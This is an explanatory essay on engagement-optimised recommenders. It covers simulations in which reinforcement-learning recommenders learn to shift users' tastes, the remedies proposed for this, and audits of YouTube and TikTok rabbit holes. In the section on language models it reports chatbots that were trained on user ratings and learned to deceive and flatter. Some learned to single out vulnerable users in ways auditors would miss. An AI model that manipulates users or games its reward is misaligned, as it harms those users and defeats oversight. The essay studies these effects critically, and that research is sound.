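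The third and fifth feeds both produce 14-post sessions, though one is worth seven times as much to Ruth as the other, so the platform can't distinguish them by session length alone. In this model, the platform is trying to help Ruth and harms her only because it takes her behaviour as proof of what she wants.

Kleinberg and colleagues show that maximising engagement still comes close to maximising benefit to users when no post is very tempting and all posts are of similar value. If more tempting posts also tend to be better, making a feed more tempting helps users up to a point. Engagement can also be a poor measure of benefit when temptation plays no part, as when a long series of instructional videos replaces a short one that would have been enough.

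This result is theoretical and doesn't measure how tempting any real feed is. It also assumes that Ruth knows roughly what a visit will be worth to her. If she overestimates it, she might keep coming back even though the visits leave her worse off.

### Are clicks more honest than answers?

Economists have traditionally trusted choices over survey answers. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), a paper about language models, summarises the concern that stated preferences tend to reflect ideals, intentions or socially desirable responses, while people make choices under real constraints. Ruth may tell a researcher that she wants to read council reports and then never open one. On this view, people's answers in the 2023 audit described the kind of Twitter users they would like to be.

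Their answers don't look especially high-minded, though. The feed built from them kept about as many attacks on the other side as Twitter's ranking did, and people trying to impress a researcher would presumably have rejected more of those. Behaviour is also ambiguous, because different actions can suggest different preferences. Democrats in the 2024 study reposted things that matched their values and replied to things that, on average, slightly conflicted with them. Anyone relying on behaviour has to decide which actions count, and a platform does this when it sets how much weight each action gets in its ranking.

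*When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the stated interests of 698 news app users with their clicks. For 77 per cent of them, the stated interests included the category they clicked on most. But that category made up only 14 per cent of the average profile, so the profiles were a poor guide to how much people would read about each subject. Users could click only on what the app showed them, so the mismatch doesn't show that they were dishonest about their interests.

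One way to discourage wishful answers is to make people trade one thing off against another. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) gave young adults a fixed number of coins to divide among types of post, based on how much they wanted to see each. It counted a gap when someone engaged with low-quality news in a mock feed but had given that type one coin or none. This method detects low-quality news that people click on but don't value. It doesn't detect the gap the economists are worried about, where people claim to value something but ignore it, as Ruth does with council reports.

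The best reply to the economists comes from people's behaviour over a longer period. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that using survey answers about individual posts in ranking can improve user retention. If those answers were only aspirations, a feed that followed them should bore people and drive them away. In the crisps model, retention is also more informative than session length, because a person's reflective side decides whether to come back. However, a consensus among practitioners is much weaker evidence than a published experiment.

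Few critics of engagement ranking want to discard clicks. Platforms collect far fewer survey answers than clicks, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using the answers to find out where engagement is a reliable sign of satisfaction. A platform can rely on its behavioural data if changes that lengthen sessions also raise satisfaction, but should rely on that data less if satisfaction falls. They also suggest watching what people do when the app proposes a break, because someone who leaves at once had probably already had enough.

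Their model treats users' tastes as fixed, so it leaves out habits that a feed might create. If reading about the high street row every day makes Ruth want to read more about it, her clicks and her answers may eventually match, and no one will be able to tell from either that the feed helped produce the preference.

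## Simulated recommenders that learn to change their users

A recommender system can get better at predicting users' clicks by learning more about their tastes, or by making their tastes easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, regard changing users' tastes as a form of cheating, because the system has altered the task instead of solving it. This can happen without any programmer intending it, whenever a system maximises reward over many steps and people's tastes respond to what they see.

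### Why planning ahead can pay

Suppose an app shows Ruth one post at a time, either ordinary news or an outraged post about the high street. News always engages her with probability 0.5. For outraged posts, the probability starts at 0.4 and rises by 0.1 with each one she sees.

A myopic system, which maximises only the next reaction, compares 0.5 with 0.4 and shows her news. Since she never sees outrage, the comparison stays the same and it shows her news every time. A reinforcement learning system that maximises total engagement over five steps compares whole sequences.

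| Post shown | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Outrage | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 3.0 |

Outrage brings in slightly less expected engagement than news at the first step, the same amount at the second and more after that. No mix of outrage and news brings in more over five steps than outrage alone, so the planner shows Ruth only outrage, and by the end her probability of engaging with it is 0.9. Over n steps, the expected total is 0.35n + 0.05n² for outrage and 0.5n for news. The totals are equal at three steps, and outrage has the higher total over any longer period until her probability reaches its maximum of 1.

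The planner's reward counts only reactions. Changing Ruth's tastes raises its total, even if the program holds no record of them. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, say a system is exploiting this kind of influence when its recommendations differ from those the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on people's later preferences. If outrage had stayed at 0.4, the planner would have shown Ruth only news, so by this definition it is exploiting its influence over her.

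*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why some tastes may be easier to satisfy than others. There may be more content to match them, or people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones. The paper also notes that YouTube and Meta have worked on reinforcement learning for recommendation.

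### Simulated audiences

Clicks alone can't establish a preference shift, but in a simulation researchers can specify each user's tastes and then see exactly how they change.

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated five users who received posts from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. Each user started with a set probability of clicking on posts from each source.

| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
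|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

They then added a polarisation rule. Whenever a left-wing or right-wing user saw a post from the opposing side, the simulation multiplied that user's probability of clicking on their own side's posts by a random factor that averaged more than 1, with the probability capped at 0.75. The rule greatly simplifies a finding by the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues that seeing a lot of opposing content can make people more polarised.

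The recommender made 30 recommendations to each user and earned a point per click. It used Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning that estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. With left-wing users, it spent about a quarter of the session on centrist and left-wing posts, which helped it identify the type of user. It then showed them mostly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on. For the second half, it switched to left-wing posts, which they now clicked on more. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The polarisation rule didn't apply to the centrist, who got centrist posts.

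A rough calculation shows why this can increase clicks. A strong-left user who sees only left-wing posts clicks on 12 out of 30 on average. Suppose ten right-wing posts were enough to raise that user's probability of clicking on a left-wing post to the limit of 0.75. Those ten would bring 1 click and the 20 left-wing posts after them would bring 15, for a total of 16.

However, a much cruder program earned similar rewards by choosing sources at random for the first ten recommendations and then sticking with whichever had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because their system kept learning the polarising strategy even though a safer one was nearly as good. The result also suggests that avoiding the polarising strategy would have reduced rewards only slightly in this simulation. They use "preferences", "opinions" and "beliefs" interchangeably, but only the probability of clicking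 changes in their model.

Carroll and colleagues modelled tastes more explicitly. Each simulated user's preference was a direction on a circle, and users got more value from posts closer to that direction. All users started near 130 degrees. The model followed an economic theory in which people partly choose their own tastes, so users moved towards preferences they expected the feed to satisfy, while giving some weight to their existing ones. The researchers also made users in certain parts of the circle choose more predictably, so a recommender could gain by moving users there.

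The planning system got 7.49 units of engagement per user, 31 per cent more than the myopic system's 5.71. The researchers then scored the same posts according to the users' starting preferences. The myopic system's posts scored 1.99 and the planner's scored −0.08, so the planner's users were engaging heavily with posts that would originally have been worth nothing to them.

Krueger and colleagues found that training can also reward long-run influence by accident. They simulated ten types of user and ten types of article. Seeing an article at the top of the list always increased a user type's interest in that kind of article, and users' interest in the article affected how likely they were to return. The recommender was a small neural network that learned only to predict the next click. The researchers ran 20 copies of it and, in some trials, used population-based training, which replaced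 the least accurate fifth of the copies with duplicates of the most accurate fifth every ten steps.

Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster, and made interests change more overall. This extra change appeared only among copies that were more than 60 per cent accurate. None of the copies was trained to plan ahead, but those that happened to make their audience more predictable scored better and multiplied.

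In a simpler game that isolates the effect, a program could gain an extra half point on each turn but would then lose a whole point on the next. A program trained to consider only the present should take the half point every time, and with ordinary training it nearly always did. When training involved selection among large populations of programs, they often learned to give it up. A company that tries several versions of a ranking for weeks and keeps the one with the best figures is selecting in a somewhat similar way, although Krueger and colleagues didn't study a real company.

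They tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each program to a different copy of the environment after every turn. If a program gives up immediate reward for later reward, the later reward goes to another program. This largely worked in the simple game but failed in the news simulation.

In all three simulations, users' tastes shift because the researchers built them to. Krueger and colleagues say so explicitly, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge choosing a set-up in which a planner would act on its incentive to manipulate people. The simulations are good evidence that ordinary training can lead a recommender to find and exploit such shifts without anyone telling it to. They don't show that real people's tastes shift this way, or by how much. In Ruth's case, if each outraged post raised her interest by 0.01 instead of 0.1, outrage would beat news only over more than 21 steps,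 and a system planning five steps ahead would never show her any.

### Shifts without planning

A myopic system can change Ruth too. Suppose it occasionally tests alternatives and shows her two outraged posts. They raise her probability of engaging with outrage to 0.6, which is higher than her probability for news, so the system switches to outrage. Switching back would then lower her expected engagement.

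*Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, a 2021 paper by Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues from Harvard and Facebook, studies a more realistic version of this loop. The system uses matrix factorisation, a common method that describes each user and each item by a list of numbers. It multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results to get a score, s. The system predicts that the user will probably like the item if s is positive and probably won't if s is negative. Items with higher scores are more likely to appear. After each reaction, the system adjusts the user's numbers to improve its predictions, without accounting for how its choices will affect the user later.

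The authors assume that users drift in whichever direction they already lean:

actual chance of liking − predicted chance = γ × a × r(s), where r(s) = 2.33 × s × e^(−s²)

Here γ measures how easily the user is influenced, from 0 to 1, and a is a scaling factor that keeps the result between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.5 and an item scores 0.5, the system predicts a 62 per cent chance that the user will like it, but the actual chance is 79 per cent. The system receives more positive reactions than it predicted, so it raises the score. At a score of 1, it predicts 73 per cent and the actual chance is 85 per cent, so the score rises again.

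For items that the user leans against, the gap has the opposite sign and the score falls. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that under mild conditions the process has only one resting point, where the user's numbers are all zero and the user leans neither way on anything. Any leaning moves the system away from that point, and the numbers keep growing. The researchers call this preference amplification. In their simulations, the system's predictions about which items people would like and which they wouldn't became increasingly certain. For users who leaned towards problematic items, the system also reached those items by way of borderline ones, even when problematic items made up only 0.1 per cent of the total.

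The theorem depends on the drift, which the authors assumed rather than measured. They also ran a trial on a real Facebook video feed, using users for whom borderline nudity had made up an average of more than 25 per cent of the videos they saw over a week. Facebook cut the scores of such videos by 90 per cent for 37,000 of these users and left the ranking unchanged for another 37,000. Over three weeks, the treated group saw progressively less borderline content than the other group, and its overall interactions, such as likes and comments, rose by up to 2 per cent.

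The trial is useful evidence that a feed can show people more of something than is good even for engagement. But it measured what users saw and how they reacted, not whether their tastes changed. The feed may have amplified a taste for these videos, or it may have responded to a few impulsive clicks that didn't reflect users' tastes.

### Penalising unwanted shifts

Carroll and colleagues propose that designers estimate how a new recommender would change its users before they release it. A model trained on past clicks predicts how users' tastes would develop under the new system, and designers compare this with changes they consider "safe". Carroll and colleagues suggest two rough standards for a safe shift: no change, or the change that would occur if people saw posts chosen at random. The more the system's engagement depends on preferences that differ from the safe ones, the more points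 it loses.

Suppose the standard for Ruth is no change in her tastes. Five outraged posts bring 3.0 in engagement, but they would have brought only 2.0 with her original tastes. If the system subtracts the full gap of 1.0, outrage scores 2.0 and news scores 2.5, so the planner shows news. Subtracting only 0.6 of the gap is also enough over five steps, because outrage then scores 2.4. Over seven steps, that penalty is too small. Outrage brings 4.9 in engagement and the gap is 2.1, so outrage scores 3.64 after the penalty, more than the 3.5 for news.

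In the simulation, Carroll and colleagues trained systems to maximise the sum of three quantities: engagement, the chosen posts' value according to users' starting preferences, and the posts' value according to the preferences users would have had after a random feed.

| System | Engagement | Value by starting preferences | Value by random-feed preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
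| Planning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Planning, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The penalised planner has the highest sum, as expected, because it was trained to maximise that sum. The method still worked when the planner trained only on a model of users learned from their past choices. That planner reached a sum of 15.52, against 3.36 for an unpenalised one trained the same way. However, the model had to be given the rule by which users pick posts according to their tastes, and with real people that rule would be a guess.

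The penalty reduced the planner's engagement by 30 per cent, which the authors call slight. A company that depends on engagement would probably consider it a large loss, particularly as the ordinary myopic system achieved more engagement than the penalised planner.

A random feed would also change Ruth's tastes. If the app chose between news and outrage by tossing a coin, her probability of engaging with outrage would rise from 0.4 to 0.65 on average over five posts. By the tastes she would develop from that feed, the planner's five outraged posts are worth 2.5, so subtracting the gap leaves outrage level with news instead of behind it. The choice of standard can therefore determine what Ruth sees, and in practice the company would make that choice.

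A penalty can also block changes that people would welcome. Suppose Ruth's interest in the council reports, which she wants to read but never opens, grows with each one she sees, just as her interest in outrage did. The calculation is the same for both, so a penalty strong enough to keep outrage out of her feed also keeps the reports out. Carroll and colleagues accept that any list of safe shifts will probably be incomplete and that their method will sometimes penalise harmless systems.

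### Taking away the reward for influence

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, suggest removing the system's reward for changing people instead of specifying which preferences people should have. The designer first marks part of the world, perhaps a person's political beliefs, as "delicate", meaning that it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately interfering with it.

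A recommendation can lead to a click directly, or it can change someone's beliefs and so lead to different clicks later. A path-specific objective counts only effects that don't pass through the delicate part of the world, which here is the user's beliefs. The system therefore values its recommendations as though those beliefs had developed as they would under some default action. If the default is to show Ruth news, her probability of clicking an outraged post stays at 0.4 in the calculation. Five outraged posts are then worth 2.0, and the system chooses news.

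So far, this gives the same answer as subtracting the full gap. But if Ruth had started at 0.6 for outrage, the system would show her outrage posts every time because she already preferred them to news, and her taste for them would grow as a side effect. A penalty of twice the gap would limit a planner to one or two outrage posts, while the path-specific objective would not limit them at all.

Farquhar and colleagues recognise that their method is safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that it is unlikely to come to harm when nobody is trying to influence it. They compare such a part to a puzzle box that opens if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically when they face influences from many directions. Proving that something is stable remains an open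 problem, though, and users' tastes in Kalimeris and colleagues' model would not be stable, because even a system with no incentive to change them makes them more extreme.

In practice, experiments alone can't identify these path-specific effects beyond a single time step. A designer would also need a trustworthy causal model of how feeds change beliefs, which researchers largely lack.

### Asking people what they want to want

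Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that neither a random feed nor a causal diagram can separate a welcome change from an unwelcome one. They would consult people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. For example, someone with a guilty pleasure enjoys a film but wishes they didn't. One author dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them, because disliking them means feeling left out of a whole cuisine.

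This would solve the problem with the council reports. If Ruth wants to become more interested in local government and less interested in rows about it, a system could let the reports change her and still hold back the outrage. People may also care how they are changed. They might accept being persuaded by good arguments but object to an app that wears them down. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could warn users about the likely effect of an item, much as film classifications do for content. It could also show users its estimate of their tastes and let them correct it.

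The system can only warn about effects it can predict, so this proposal needs the same missing knowledge as the others. Ruth's answers might also be wishful. Ashton and Franklin themselves raise the deeper objection that a system that obeys meta-preferences could try to change those too. They believe meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but say nobody knows how easily a recommender could shift them.

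Suppose, too, that Ruth comes to welcome the change. She would have refused the outraged posts before seeing them, but afterwards she says she is glad to be angry about something that matters. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) set out this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Researchers usually give a system one fixed reward function, a rule for scoring how good each outcome is. In the 2024 paper, the rule can depend on the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can alter, so the same person may score the same action differently before and after the change.

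In their example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He values the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each further exposure at +100. If the system maximizes the sum of Bob's reactions as they occur, it converts him, because five exposures score −100 + 400 = 300. The authors argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning implicitly use this objective, because they count each click according to what the person wants at that moment.

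Using Bob's initial preferences instead protects him if he starts out sceptical. If he already believes in conspiracies when the system learns his preferences, it will keep recommending conspiracy content even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. The mathematics doesn't determine whether his earlier or later preferences are right. In a different example, the same numbers can describe an influence that most people would approve of.

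Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose preferences should count. Each one either encourages some undesirable influence or is so cautious that the system should often do nothing. They remain fairly hopeful, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change without first settling the theory. The comparison is reasonable, but a friend usually has no stake in which wishes are followed, while a platform earns money from some of a user's possible tastes and not from others. If the platform decides which changes in taste are acceptable, it has a reason to judge the profitable ones leniently.

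### Language models trained on users' approval

A similar problem arises when companies train chatbots on users' approval, such as taps on a thumbs-up button, because the answers influence the same users who rate them.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams and Carroll trained language models by reinforcement learning on ratings from simulated users, in settings meant to resemble everyday use. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users to get good ratings. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. This makes the behaviour hard to detect. If vulnerable users account for 2 per cent of conversations, an auditor who reads 50 conversations at random has a 36 per cent chance of seeing none that involve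 a vulnerable user.

The models in that study are now old, and the researchers again invented the simulated users, including the vulnerable ones. The 2 per cent finding also differs from a preference shift, because the models learned to find users who were already susceptible to manipulation and did not have to make them susceptible.

A commercial case followed in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Trials with a small share of users had looked favourable, although some expert testers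 had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, it is unclear from this episode how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

Later that year, Myra Cheng and colleagues tested the effect of flattery on real people in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. In two experiments with about 1,600 participants in total, people who received flattering answers about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those answers as better and were more willing to use the model again. A company that trained on such ratings would reward the answers that had changed people's judgement. The experiments recorded opinions and intentions soon after the answers, so they don't show whether anyone's lasting preferences shifted.

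## YouTube and the claim that recommendations lead viewers to extremes

Google has recommended videos to real YouTube viewers using a system that plans ahead. Whether such a system gains by changing people's tastes, as the simulated ones did, depends partly on what it is rewarded for and how far ahead it plans.

### From clicks to viewing time

YouTube initially favoured videos that people were likely to click on. In 2012 it began to favour videos that kept people watching, because a misleading title can attract clicks without holding anyone's attention. Suppose Ruth has a 20 per cent chance of clicking on "You won't BELIEVE what they're doing to our high street" and would give up after 30 seconds. She has a 10 per cent chance of clicking on a documentary about town centres, which she would watch for six minutes. The first video would rank higher on clicks, but the documentary would rank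 higher on expected viewing time (0.6 minutes against 0.1), although viewing time is also only a proxy objective.

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google applied reinforcement learning to YouTube. A neural network turns a viewer's history into a list of numbers, which the system uses to give each of millions of videos a probability of selection. A separate model then ranks the selected videos along with candidates from other programs. During training, the system adds up the reward over the four to ten hours after a recommendation. If the total is high, it becomes more likely to recommend the same video to similar viewers. A video that the viewer doesn't click on gets no reward. The paper gives no formula for the reward, which it says reflects various user activities, but the team judged its experiments mainly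 by viewing time.

Most of the training data came from earlier recommenders, so a video could look good because an old system had shown it constantly. To correct for this, the team weighted each example by the new system's probability of choosing the video divided by the old systems' probability. If the old systems chose a prank video 90 per cent of the time and a documentary 10 per cent, while the new one chooses each half the time, each documentary example counts 5 times and each prank example about 0.56 times. A second correction accounted for YouTube showing a whole page of videos. Once a video is likely to make the page, training stops raising its probability of being chosen, which leaves room for others.

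| Change tested on YouTube | Viewing time | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from some randomised recommendations | +0.07% | not given |
| Correcting for what older systems had shown | no significant change | +0.53% |
| Allowing for a whole page of videos | +0.85% | −0.16% |

Each test compared two versions of the reinforcement learning system, so the 0.85 per cent gain came from one refinement. The paper gives no figure for how much better reinforcement learning did than a system without it.

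Someone could watch dozens of videos in ten hours, so training might reward an early video that makes later ones more engaging, but it would not directly reward a change in taste that took weeks to increase engagement. Chen and colleagues did not measure whether viewers' tastes changed.

Facebook has used reinforcement learning to decide which notifications to send. Its earlier system scored each one by a weighted sum of predicted reactions, much as a feed does, and the score could be high even for someone who was about to open the app anyway. The replacement, which Gauci, Conti and colleagues (2019) describe in *Horizon*, estimates the total future reward from sending a notification and from dropping it, and sends it only if sending is better by a large enough margin. Activity on Facebook earns a reward, and each notification sent incurs a penalty. *Horizon* reports a "significant improvement"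 in activity but gives no figure. Another version, for people who manage Facebook pages, was trained on several weeks of data to capture their longer-term responses.

These papers are several years old, and little is public about the current systems. Outsiders depend on occasional technical papers, as Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. The 2019 paper doesn't show how far ahead YouTube's system plans now or how it weighs viewing time against other reactions. Recommendations account for over 70 per cent of YouTube viewing, according to Jiang, Arya and colleagues (2026) in *Long Story Short*.

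### What the rabbit-hole claim says

In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in the New York Times that YouTube's recommendations seemed to "constantly up the stakes". She wrote that videos of Donald Trump's rallies led to white supremacist rants and videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons, a pattern people came to call the rabbit hole.

The claim is that recommendations cause viewers to watch more extreme videos than they would otherwise have chosen. Suppose Ruth watches a video against closing the high street to cars, and within an hour recommendations have led her to one that calls the closure a plot to confine residents to their homes. That supports the claim only if she wouldn't have found the second video anyway, through a search or a friend's link. The claim that YouTube creates a filter bubble, in which it keeps offering her videos she agrees with, is weaker because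 the videos needn't become more extreme. Either claim could be true without the videos changing her opinions.

### Automated accounts and browsing logs

Many researchers have used automated accounts that watch videos according to fixed rules and record what YouTube recommends. Liu and colleagues summarise one such audit, in which Haroon and colleagues used 100,000 accounts and argued that YouTube directed right-wing users to ideologically extreme videos. The videos became only slightly more extreme along the chain of recommendations, but the share from conspiratorial and otherwise problematic channels grew.

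In *Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Brown, Bisbee and colleagues (2026) found that users were in mild ideological echo chambers, mainly because of their own behaviour. In earlier work by the same group, participants logged in to their own accounts and followed recommendations according to a fixed rule for more than 20 steps. The recommended videos leaned centre-right regardless of the participant's politics.

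Browsing logs record what people watched, but not the recommendations they ignored. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) reviews studies that followed people for many months. On average, people did not watch more radical videos as time passed or as a session went on, and those who watched them also tended to visit similar material elsewhere on the web. Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and others studied 1,181 Americans between July and December 2020. According to Popular Science's *YouTube’s extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow*, exposure to extremist videos was concentrated in a small group who were already predisposed to them. These viewers often subscribed to the channels, though a recommendation may have introduced them to those channels.

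### Bots that copied real viewers

Hosseinmardi and colleagues combined the two approaches. From a panel of 87,988 Americans, they selected 125 viewers, of whom 32 watched mostly centrist news and 93 watched varying amounts of far-right video. For each viewer, four bots watched the same 60 videos from that person's history, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos, while the other three each followed 60 recommendations. Of those three, one always accepted the "up next" video, one chose at random from the sidebar and one chose at random from the homepage.

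The bots that followed recommendations ended up watching videos that were less partisan than those watched by the bot that copied the person. The difference was small for centrist viewers. For the others, it grew by about 0.002 to 0.003 with each far-right video among the first 60, so thirty more far-right videos would widen it by roughly one standard deviation across videos (0.08).

A second test used the viewing histories of 44 far-right viewers. A bot watched 30 videos from one of these histories, then switched to a centrist's history. Far-right videos almost disappeared from its sidebar within 30 to 40 more videos, but a few remained on the homepage after 90. They faded from the homepage more slowly when the bot had first watched 120 videos from the far-right history.

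This is strong evidence against the idea that YouTube pushes anyone who passively accepts its suggestions towards extremes, but it is less decisive about people who choose among them. Suppose one of 30 videos in Ruth's sidebar is extreme, and she clicks on it out of curiosity. A bot choosing at random would pick it one time in 30. Ruth's viewing then looks more extreme than the bot's, and the method attributes the difference to her preferences, even though YouTube recommended the video. Years of earlier recommendations may also have helped form those preferences.

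The bots also compressed months of viewing into two or three days. Hosseinmardi and colleagues doubted that this mattered much but couldn't rule it out. The viewing histories they used came only from desktop computers, and they gave every video on a channel the same partisan score.

### Experiments with altered recommendations

Liu and colleagues tested whether slanted recommendations change opinions. They built a site resembling YouTube, filled it with real videos and recommendations, and ran four experiments with 8,883 participants in total. The first was about gun control and the others about the minimum wage.

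In the first three, participants completed an opinion survey about a week before the viewing session. They then watched up to five videos, choosing each new one from four recommendations. Some participants were shown two recommendations that agreed with the previous video and two that opposed it, while others were shown three that agreed and one that opposed. Sessions averaged 23 minutes, and participants took a second survey immediately afterward.

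Averaged across the three experiments, the slanted recommendations raised the liberal share of liberals' video choices by 6 percentage points and lowered the liberal share of conservatives' choices by 12. They had little effect on opinions, which the researchers measured from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The only differences too large to put down to chance were in the third experiment, where slanted recommendations moved conservatives 0.03 to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 to the right. The researchers found no consistent effect on affective polarisation or trust in the media.

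These results are informative because the first three experiments could reliably detect shifts of about 0.02 to 0.04. The choice of first video moved moderates' opinions, in some cases by two or three times that much, so people's answers could change within one session.

The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" effect by showing participants a fixed series of videos that either became more extreme or stayed equally extreme. The series that became more extreme had no detectable extra effect on opinions, even though participants could not choose what to watch.

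### Shorts and TikTok

Short videos give viewers less choice because the next one appears automatically. In *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025), Mert Can Cakmak's team studied the recommendations that followed clips about the South China Sea dispute and Taiwan's 2024 election. Political content fell sharply over successive recommendations, and entertainment came to dominate. Tubefilter (2025) reported that the team started from more than 2,100 videos and simulated 50 recommendations from each.

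How much TikTok recommends videos on a contentious topic seems to depend on the topic. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, ran 68 automated accounts for up to 16 days. In one test, each account began by watching 25 videos on a single contentious topic. It then spent about an hour a day on the feed, watching, liking and bookmarking videos that matched its assigned view, as well as any about cooking. Over 15 days, the eight accounts assigned to US politics saw 5,117 political videos. The eight accounts for each other topic saw fewer videos on their topic: 735 about the flat earth theory, 126 about vaccines and 6 about climate change, as cooking videos came to dominate their feeds.

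The political accounts mostly saw videos from their own side and did not drift towards either extreme. Four more accounts, run in January 2026, liked left-wing and right-wing videos equally, but TikTok showed them mostly videos opposed to right-wing politics. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, ran 323 experiments with automated accounts and found the opposite slant. Dolan (2026), in *TikTok disproportionately served anti-Democratic videos during the 2024 election, study finds*, reports that these accounts saw more conservative and anti-Democratic content whatever their initial interests. In both periods, the slant went against the party that held the White House. Attacks on whoever is in power may do well on TikTok, but neither audit tested that explanation.

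Some evidence fits the popular fear better. Next Gen Men's *Recommending Toxicity* summarises an audit of YouTube Shorts and TikTok in which every account posing as a man received anti-feminist and other extremist content, including accounts that had not looked for it. This exposure is worrying, but the finding doesn't show how many real men would keep watching, or whether they would have found such videos without the recommendations.

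### Why the methods disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what recommendations are compared with. Suppose that, on a scale of political slant where 0 is neutral, the videos a viewer chooses average 0.5 and the videos YouTube recommends to that viewer average 0.2. An audit that compares the recommendations with a neutral feed would find a slant of 0.2. Hosseinmardi and colleagues compare recommendations with the viewer's own choices, which in this example would show a moderating effect of 0.3. Both results would be correct, but only the second comparison bears directly on whether recommendations take viewers further than they would have gone themselves.

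The studies also define extremity differently. A recommender can lead viewers to more conspiracy videos without leading them further left or right, so an average political score may not reflect the change.

In 2019 YouTube changed its algorithm and claimed that this had cut viewing of "borderline content and harmful misinformation" by 50 to 70 per cent. Tufekci could therefore have been right in 2018, even though later studies found little sign of a rabbit hole. Hosseinmardi and colleagues say that nobody outside YouTube can recreate the old system to check. Efstratiou and colleagues point out that YouTube has also closed the data access that made many early audits possible. Liu and colleagues partly avoid the problem by making recommendations more slanted than YouTube's own at the time, but a 23-minute session can't reproduce years of using the earlier system.

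### Slow changes and heavy viewers

If an evening of slanted recommendations moved someone's opinion by 0.001 on Liu and colleagues' scale, their experiments would not detect it. If such shifts added up, 200 evenings would move the person's opinion by 0.2. But the shifts might equally fade by the next morning, and a survey taken straight after the videos can't show which happens.

Longer studies of YouTube also have limits. In an experiment, Haroon and colleagues encouraged more than 2,000 frequent users to watch more balanced news and detected no change in attitudes, but they didn't test what happens when recommendations become more extreme. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics on the Formation* (2026) combined a year of viewing history with two surveys of 1,100 Americans. Researchers can use such records to detect slow changes, but without random assignment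 they can't tell whether the videos caused them. In experiments on Facebook and X, researchers have altered real feeds for weeks or months, but those feeds work differently from YouTube's.

An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. If 1 per cent of participants moved by 0.3 and nobody else moved, the average would shift by only 0.003. In Hosseinmardi and colleagues' sample, 1.12 per cent of viewing histories were dominated by far-right videos. At that rate, an ordinary experiment with 2,500 people might include about 28 such viewers, divided between its groups. Liu and colleagues found no sign that effects varied with age, education, political interest or YouTube use, but they acknowledge that their samples could have missed a small, highly susceptible group.

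## Switching the ranking off at Facebook and on at X

In 2020, researchers replaced the ranked feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones and detected no change in their political attitudes. In 2023, another team switched some X users from ranked to chronological feeds and others from chronological to ranked. Turning the ranking off had no detectable effect on political attitudes, but people who switched to the ranked feed became somewhat more conservative on several issues. The two results may be consistent if a ranked feed's effects persist after someone stops using it.

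### Chronological feeds during the 2020 election

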